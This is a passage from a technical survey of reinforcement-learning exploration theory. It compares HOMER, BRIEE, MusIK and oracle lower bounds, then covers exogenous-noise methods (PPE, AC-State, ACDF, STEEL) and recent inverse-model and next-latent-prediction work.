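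BRIEE trains its decoder adversarially. One part of the algorithm searches for a function of the next observation whose average value the current decoder can't predict, and another part adjusts the decoder until it can. Training stops when the search finds no such function.

On the combination lock, BRIEE also solved horizons up to 100 and needed fewer episodes than HOMER. BRIEE uses the real reward from the start, so it can benefit from rewards given along the way. When Zhang and colleagues changed a 30-step lock to reward every correct action, BRIEE solved it about twice as fast. HOMER ignores the reward during its exploration phase, so the change would not have helped it there.

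BRIEE's bound on the number of episodes grows with 1/ε^4, so halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by 16. Mhammedi and colleagues brought the growth back to 1/ε^2, which lowers the factor to 4, without restoring the reachability assumption. Their algorithm, MusIK, builds covers step by step as HOMER does, but replaces the test for imposters with a multi-step inverse model, which predicts an action from an earlier and a later observation.

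MusIK's cover may leave out any state that no policy can reach with probability at least ε. The hard part was proving that errors in these rare states don't build up from step to step. Mhammedi and colleagues did this by analysing an imaginary environment with one extra action that ends the episode. They compared MusIK with policies that take this action whenever they enter a state that's too hard to reach, so what happens after such a state no longer affects the comparison.

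The table compares the main terms of the bounds, where S is the number of hidden states:

| Algorithm | Accuracy | Hidden states | Needs reachability | Efficient with its oracles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLIVE | 1/ε^2 | S^3 | No | No |
| HOMER | 1/ε^2 | S^8 | Yes | Yes |
| BRIEE | 1/ε^4 | S^8 | No | Yes |
| MusIK (cover only) | 1/ε^2 | S^13 | No | Yes |

MusIK thus has the best combination of assumptions and accuracy, but the worst dependence on S. Turning its cover into a near-optimal policy also requires a more accurate cover, with ε/(2SH^2) in place of ε, which multiplies the main bound by 4S^2H^4. Mhammedi and colleagues describe the dependence on S, K and H as loose. In their experiment, MusIK solved the 100-step lock with almost three times fewer episodes than HOMER or BRIEE, although its bound has a higher power of S than theirs.

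### Which oracle does exploration need?

HOMER, BRIEE and MusIK each assume a different oracle, so their efficiency claims are hard to compare. The most basic candidate for an oracle is ordinary regression, where the learner receives observations whose labels depend, on average, only on the hidden state, and predicts the labels of new observations. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi showed in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* that exploration can take much more computation than regression.

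Their proof uses a problem from cryptography called learning parities with noise. The secret is a set of positions in a string of bits. The learner sees random strings, each with an extra bit that indicates whether the secret positions contain an odd number of ones, but this bit is wrong with probability 1/2 − δ. Finding the secret gets harder as δ shrinks.

In a regression problem, the label provides information about the hidden state, but an explorer has no such label and can only compare noisy observations with each other. Combining two of these noisy bits, each wrong with probability 1/2 − δ, gives a bit that is wrong with probability 1/2 − 2δ^2. If δ is 0.01, the useful signal falls from 0.01 to 0.0002. Golowich and his co-authors built Block MDPs in which, if the parity problem becomes hard quickly enough as δ shrinks, exploration takes longer than regression by any polynomial factor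 they choose.

They also proved that a regression oracle is not enough when the agent does receive a reward. In their construction, every fixed sequence of actions gives the same probabilities of reaching the hidden states, so an efficient agent can't produce labels that would make the oracle useful. Regression is enough in some easier settings: one-step problems, environments with deterministic hidden dynamics, and learning from data that already cover the environment well.

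In *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, Rohatgi and Foster found that an oracle for two-context regression is both sufficient and necessary for reward-free exploration, under a mild technical condition. The name refers to the label's dependence on the hidden states behind two observations, as in HOMER's task of telling real transitions from imposters. Rohatgi and Foster's algorithm simplifies HOMER and removes the reachability assumption by building the covers repeatedly, keeping the policies from earlier rounds to help find missed states.

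To prove that two-context regression is necessary, they showed how to solve any such problem with an exploration algorithm. They turn each example into a two-step episode. The agent sees the first observation and chooses a number a between 0 and 1 as its guess of the label y. The second observation then appears with probability 1 − (a − y)^2, and otherwise the agent goes to a dead end. A policy that reaches a particular second state as often as possible must therefore guess well for that state. A policy cover contains, for each second state, a policy that guesses well, and a further regression learns which policy to use.

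A simulator that can reset to any earlier observation makes the problem easier, because the agent can try the same action many times from the same observation and learn to recognise the results. Rohatgi and Foster proved that ordinary regression is enough in this case, which is strong evidence that resets reduce the computation needed.

Related work now studies exploration by language models, which starts from a pre-trained model. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) treats the model as an oracle that the learner can sample from, and analyses how the efficiency of exploration depends on how well the model's responses already cover near-optimal ones. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) introduces RepExp, which uses a model's internal representations to select diverse responses. RepExp is a simplified, practical version of an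 algorithm with proven computational benefits in a linear setting.

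## How can an agent ignore what it cannot affect?

HOMER and its successors can ignore noise that is fresh at every step, such as the random errors of a camera sensor. They can't ignore a television playing a film in the background, because each frame depends on the one before. In a Block MDP, the latent state contains everything that carries over from one step to the next, so it has to include the current frame of the film as well as the agent's position. A robot arm with nine positions and a film of 1,000 frames can therefore produce up to 9,000 latent states, although the film has no effect on what the arm can do.

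A jump in the film lets HOMER's classifier detect an imposter even if the arm's movement looks plausible, so images with different frames go into different groups. With 1,000 times as many groups, the N^8 term in HOMER's bound grows by a factor of 10^24. OLIVE has a similar problem. Efroni, Misra and colleagues showed in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021) that Bellman rank can grow in proportion to the number of possible background states.

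### Splitting the latent state in two

Efroni and colleagues imagine an agent walking past a pond, with a camera that also picks up ducks, ripples and changes in the sunlight. They introduced the Exogenous Block MDP, or Ex-BMDP, in which the latent state has two parts. The control-endogenous state s is the part that the agent can affect or that affects what it can do. The exogenous noise e is everything else. The two parts develop separately:

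p(s′, e′ | s, e, a) = p(s′ | s, a) · p(e′ | e)

The action a appears only in the first factor, and the noise e does not influence s. A person walking past in the background is noise, but a person who blocks the robot's arm belongs to the control-endogenous state s. The starting values of s and e are independent, and each observation identifies both.

Their algorithm, Predictive Path Elimination (PPE), learns to reach every control-endogenous state. It stores fixed sequences of actions, called paths, and proceeds as follows at each step of the episode:

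1. Extend every stored path by each of the K possible actions.
2. Many times over, pick one of the extended paths at random, follow it from the start and record the final observation.
3. Train a classifier to predict from this observation which path the agent followed.
4. If two paths receive nearly the same probability on average across the observations, delete one of them.

Suppose there are four paths and two of them lead to the same bench. For any image taken at the bench, the ideal classifier gives each of these two paths a probability of 1/2 and the other two a probability of 0. The ducks don't change these probabilities, because the agent followed its path without reacting to them. PPE therefore keeps one of the two paths to the bench, however many arrangements of ducks there are.

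The number of episodes is of order

S^2 K^2 H · ln(|F|SKH/δ),

where S is the number of control-endogenous states and |F| the number of candidate classifiers. The number of noise states does not appear. Efroni and colleagues tested PPE on a combination lock with background bits that each flipped with probability 0.1 at every step. PPE solved every length they tried, up to 40 steps, while HOMER failed at all of them within 500,000 episodes.

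The guarantee requires actions to have almost deterministic effects on s, and every episode to begin in almost the same control-endogenous state. Without a fixed start, the same path would lead to different states in different episodes. Someone would therefore have to return a physical robot to its starting state after every episode.

### Predicting the first action

Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, removed the need for resets. Their algorithm, AC-State, learns from a single continuous run. It trains an encoder f, which gives each observation one of a finite number of labels. A second model receives the labels of two observations that are k steps apart and predicts the first action the agent took between them. The loss for one such pair is

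−log P(a_t | f(x_t), f(x_{t+k}); k).

AC-State averages this loss over many pairs, with k drawn at random between 1 and a chosen maximum. It looks for the encoder that uses the fewest labels among those with the lowest average loss.

Predicting over several steps matters because, as Misra and colleagues had shown for HOMER, one-step action prediction can merge states that the agent needs to distinguish. Lamb and colleagues saw this happen with a real robot arm that moved around a three-by-three grid. A one-step model merged the three positions in the middle row. Walls put these positions several moves apart, so any single move into or out of one of them had its other end outside the row, and the model could still identify the move from that outside position.

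Longer gaps can separate such positions. Suppose an agent can reach room 1 from some starting point in two steps only by first going left, and room 2 only by first going right. The model can then predict the first action only if the encoder gives the two rooms different labels.

The noise drops out because of Bayes' rule. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the agent picks action a in state s, and P_k(s′ | s, a) the probability that it is in s′ k steps after taking that action. The best possible prediction is

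P(a | x_t, x_{t+k}; k) = π(a | s) P_k(s′ | s, a) / [ sum over actions b of π(b | s) P_k(s′ | s, b) ].

The television is equally likely to change from one frame to another whichever action the agent took, so the probability of that change appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

This cancellation depends on how the agent chooses its actions while collecting data. If a robot moved left more often during advertisements, the picture on the screen would help predict the action, and the best encoder would have to retain it. An agent that acts at random avoids this problem, but one that plans with the learned labels avoids it only if the labels are free of noise, and Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that they may not be in practice.

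Even with suitable data, prediction alone does not remove the noise, because the action can be predicted just as well from the entire image as from the arm's position alone. AC-State therefore needs a bottleneck, which limits how much information the encoder can pass on. In practice, it uses a standard penalty on information and then replaces each representation with the nearest of a limited number of stored codes.

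### What the theorem covers

Lamb and colleagues' theorem concerns the limit of unlimited data and perfect training. It states that no coarser grouping of the observations than the true control-endogenous states can support the best prediction of the first action. Since the true states do support it, an encoder with the fewest labels should recover them. (The proof contained an error about how large k has to be, discussed below.)

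The theorem assumes a finite number of control-endogenous states with deterministic dynamics. It also assumes a bounded diameter D, so the agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps. Lamb and colleagues note that this excludes environments that are unsafe or allow irreversible changes, such as those where a robot can get permanently stuck or damage itself. Without resets, the assumption also rules out the combination lock, because the agent can't leave its dead end.

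Finally, the theorem assumes that the data cover every control-endogenous state and every action in it, so it doesn't address how to collect such data, which is the hard part of exploration. A random policy eventually covers everything, but it can take exponentially many steps in environments where one wrong action undoes a lot of progress.

For such environments, Lamb and colleagues propose a version of AC-State that explores using the labels it has learned so far. It counts visits to each label, chooses a rarely visited one as its goal, takes one random action, and follows the shortest known route to the goal. It trains only on predicting the random action. This version uses the counting methods of small MDPs, but there is no proof that it explores efficiently.

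### From a robot arm to a house

The robot arm moved at random among its nine positions for six hours, producing 14,000 samples. A television, flashing lights, drinking-bird toys and passing people served as distractions. AC-State's labels gave the arm's true position with 99.83% accuracy, compared with 86.75% for the one-step model and about 21% for an autoencoder. When Lamb and colleagues trained a network to redraw the scene from the labels, it drew the arm in the right place and left the television blank.

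In a second environment, the agent saw nine mazes at once but controlled a figure in only one. The figures in the other eight moved at random. Each maze had 68 positions, so the background had 68^8 possible arrangements, or about 5 × 10^14. AC-State recovered the agent's own position almost perfectly from 3,000 samples.

Lamb and colleagues then made exploration harder by adding actions that sent the agent back to the start. A third of all actions caused a reset, so an agent acting at random had a (2/3)^20 chance, or about 1 in 3,300, of going 20 steps without one. The planning version of AC-State visited all 68 positions within 25,000 samples, while an agent acting at random reached at most 25% of them. AC-State needed some spare labels, exploring the whole maze with 80 available but only 81% of it with 50.

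The last test used photographs of a real house, with 20,000 samples from an agent that moved between viewpoints at random. The camera also tilted up or down at random. AC-State identified the viewpoint and discarded the tilt, which the other methods kept.

All these environments have few distinct positions, as the theorem requires. The full coverage in the reset maze is an experimental result and does not follow from the theorem.

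### Two errors and a repair

Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, found that AC-State can fail even when all its stated assumptions hold. Lamb and colleagues had claimed that gaps of up to D steps were enough to separate all states, but a graph with four states disproves this.

In state a, action L leads to b and action R leads to d. Both actions lead from b to c, from c to a, and from d to a. The longest of the shortest paths between states has three steps, for example from d through a and b to c, so D = 3. The first action matters only in a, and the table shows where the agent can be afterwards.

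| Steps after leaving a | If the first action was L | If the first action was R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | d |
| 2 | c | a |
| 3 | a | b or d |
| 4 | b or d | a or c |

Within three steps, c and d never appear in the same row. The model is given the number of steps, so it can predict the first action without distinguishing c from d, and an encoder with the fewest labels merges them. The fourth row separates them, because d now implies L and c implies R. The merger matters because the agent can choose which of the two states to visit, and a later task might reward only one of them.

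Levine and colleagues proved that if some number of steps can distinguish two states, a maximum of 2D^2 + D steps is enough to do so. That is 21 steps for D = 3 and 210 for D = 10. They also constructed graphs in which AC-State fails with any maximum below roughly D^2/2, so a maximum that works for every graph must grow quadratically with D.

In periodic environments, where the agent can return to a state only after a multiple of some fixed number of steps, there may be no maximum that is large enough. Levine and colleagues give an example with two loops that share a starting state. Action L sends the agent around one loop and R around the other, and both bring it back after three steps. One step after the start, the agent is in the first state of a loop, and two steps after, it is in the second. Since the model is given the number of steps, the only other information it needs is which loop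 the agent is in, so AC-State merges the first and second states of each loop.

Their corrected algorithm, ACDF, raises the maximum gap to 2D^2 + D and adds a second prediction task, in which a forward model predicts the next label from the current label and action. In the example, the first state of a loop leads to the second, which leads back to the start. If both had the same label, the forward model could not predict the next label. The longer gap is still necessary because forward prediction alone would not separate c from d in the four-state graph, where both lead to a.

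Merging states is sometimes harmless when the dynamics are periodic. Lamb and colleagues describe a ring of six states in which the agent moves one place forwards or backwards at each step. They count it as an error if a one-step model merges opposite states, but this merger loses only whether the agent is on an odd or an even place. That alternates at every step whatever the agent does, so it is a clock and therefore exogenous noise. Levine and colleagues' proof relies on the same distinction. Merged states either lead to different labels, which the forward model detects, or differ only by such a clock.

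### A guarantee for a finite amount of data

ACDF's guarantee, like AC-State's, holds only for unlimited data. In *Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP using a Single Trajectory* (2024), the same three authors, Levine, Stone and Zhang, later obtained a finite bound for a single run without resets. Their algorithm, STEEL, replaces resets with loops.

In each round, STEEL repeats a fixed sequence of actions. Since the control-endogenous dynamics are deterministic, the agent must eventually cycle through the same states, so STEEL can collect many observations of each one. It chooses each sequence so that, from any state on its current map, the agent will eventually make a move that isn't on the map. Each round therefore adds at least one new transition, and the map is complete after at most SK rounds.

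STEEL must also observe each state against varied backgrounds, so it waits between samples. The waiting time depends on the mixing time t, roughly the number of steps after which the current background is little help in predicting the future one. The designer must supply upper limits on t and on the number of states. A background film on a fixed loop never mixes in this sense, because its current frame determines all later ones.

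With probability at least 1 − δ, STEEL learns the exact transitions between the control-endogenous states and an encoder whose error rate is at most ε in each state. If the designer's limit on the number of states is N, the number of steps is of order

N D S^2 K · ln(|F|/δ) + S K t · ln(N|F|/δ) + (S^2 D + S t) · ln(|F|/δ) / ε,

up to further logarithmic factors. The number of background states affects the bound only through the mixing time.

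In the nine-maze environment, STEEL succeeded in all its runs but took about 41 million steps, while AC-State and ACDF took roughly 1,000 to 10,000. It did better on problems that random play cannot solve. On a lock with 40 states, where a wrong action returns the agent to the start, STEEL needed 8 to 10 million steps, while a random attempt gets through with a probability of about 10^−12.

### Inverse models in 2026

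Recent work uses action prediction to train world models, which predict how an environment responds to actions. Many of these models predict a compact representation of the next image instead of the image itself. They can collapse, because an encoder that gives every image the same representation makes prediction trivial. An inverse model prevents this because it cannot recover the action from two identical representations.

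*Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) used a one-step inverse model as its only protection against collapse. In a simple test with one dot that the agent controlled and another that moved at random, the learned representation tracked the first dot but not the second. A planner using the model to move a cube with a simulated robot gripper succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 59% when it used a model that instead pushed its representations towards a bell-shaped distribution. The two methods performed about equally well on three simpler tasks.

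Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models*, varied the colours and styles in which the same movements appeared. In Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block, a one-step inverse loss raised planning success from 72.2% to 87.5% with a single appearance and from 9.1% to 77.2% with 24 appearances. When they shuffled the action labels, success fell to 9.4%, so the gain depended on correct information about the actions.

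They also proved that forward prediction is not enough. Suppose two equally common actions, −1 and +1, lead from the same state to different outcomes, and the encoder merges these outcomes. A forward model can still predict the merged representation perfectly, but an inverse model can do no better than guess 0 for the action, which gives a squared error of 1 every time. Training with an inverse loss therefore discourages the encoder from merging the outcomes.

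Shi and colleagues call this an inductive bias, not a guarantee that the model recovers the complete dynamics. Their test was also easier than ignoring a moving television, because the appearance stayed the same throughout each trajectory. The representation still contained information about appearance, and the success rate with unseen appearances was only 13.4%.

AC-State's theorem does not apply to either paper. Ivashkov and colleagues state that the earlier results for finite state spaces do not transfer to their setting, which has continuous states and actions and a one-step model. They also warn that the encoder may retain uncontrollable distractions if they correlate with the actions in the data. AC-State avoids this problem by requiring a policy independent of the noise.

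### Predicting the next latent state

Langford's later work on latent states turned to transformers, the neural networks behind most language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, such as words or parts of words, and after each one computes a vector, called a hidden state, that it uses to predict the next token. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, including Langford, 2025) added a second objective, Next-Latent Prediction (NextLat). During training, a small extra network predicts the next hidden state from the current one and the next token.

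Teoh and colleagues proved that if both predictions are perfect, each hidden state is a belief state, which contains everything in the past sequence that helps to predict the future. The hidden state gives the probabilities of the next token. Together with that token, it gives the next hidden state, which gives the probabilities of the token after that, and so on. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, because a transformer can look up earlier tokens at any step and does not have to summarise them in one vector.

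They trained models on taxi routes through Manhattan, written as sequences of turns. For new pairs of start and destination, 98.7% of NextLat's routes were valid, compared with 97.0% for an ordinary transformer. When random detours replaced three-quarters of the model's choices, 95% of NextLat's routes were valid, compared with 85% for the transformer. A model trained to predict several tokens ahead did almost as well as NextLat, with 98.1% valid routes without detours and 95% with them. In language models with 1.3 billion parameters, NextLat raised average benchmark accuracy only from 58.82% to 59.21%.

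Langford writes that the objective "enables extrapolation". The clearest evidence comes from a task in which the model tracks successive rearrangements of five objects. After training on sequences of 12 tokens, the small extra network was more than 95% accurate on sequences of 36, while the transformer trained alongside it did not generalise beyond 12.

NextLat resembles the forward model in ACDF, with the next token in place of the action, but it retains different information. AC-State discards whatever the agent can't affect, while a belief state must contain anything that helps predict future tokens. If the tokens described the robot's room, NextLat would have to track the film on the television. Its theorem also allows superfluous information in the hidden state, whereas AC-State explicitly looks for the smallest set of labels.
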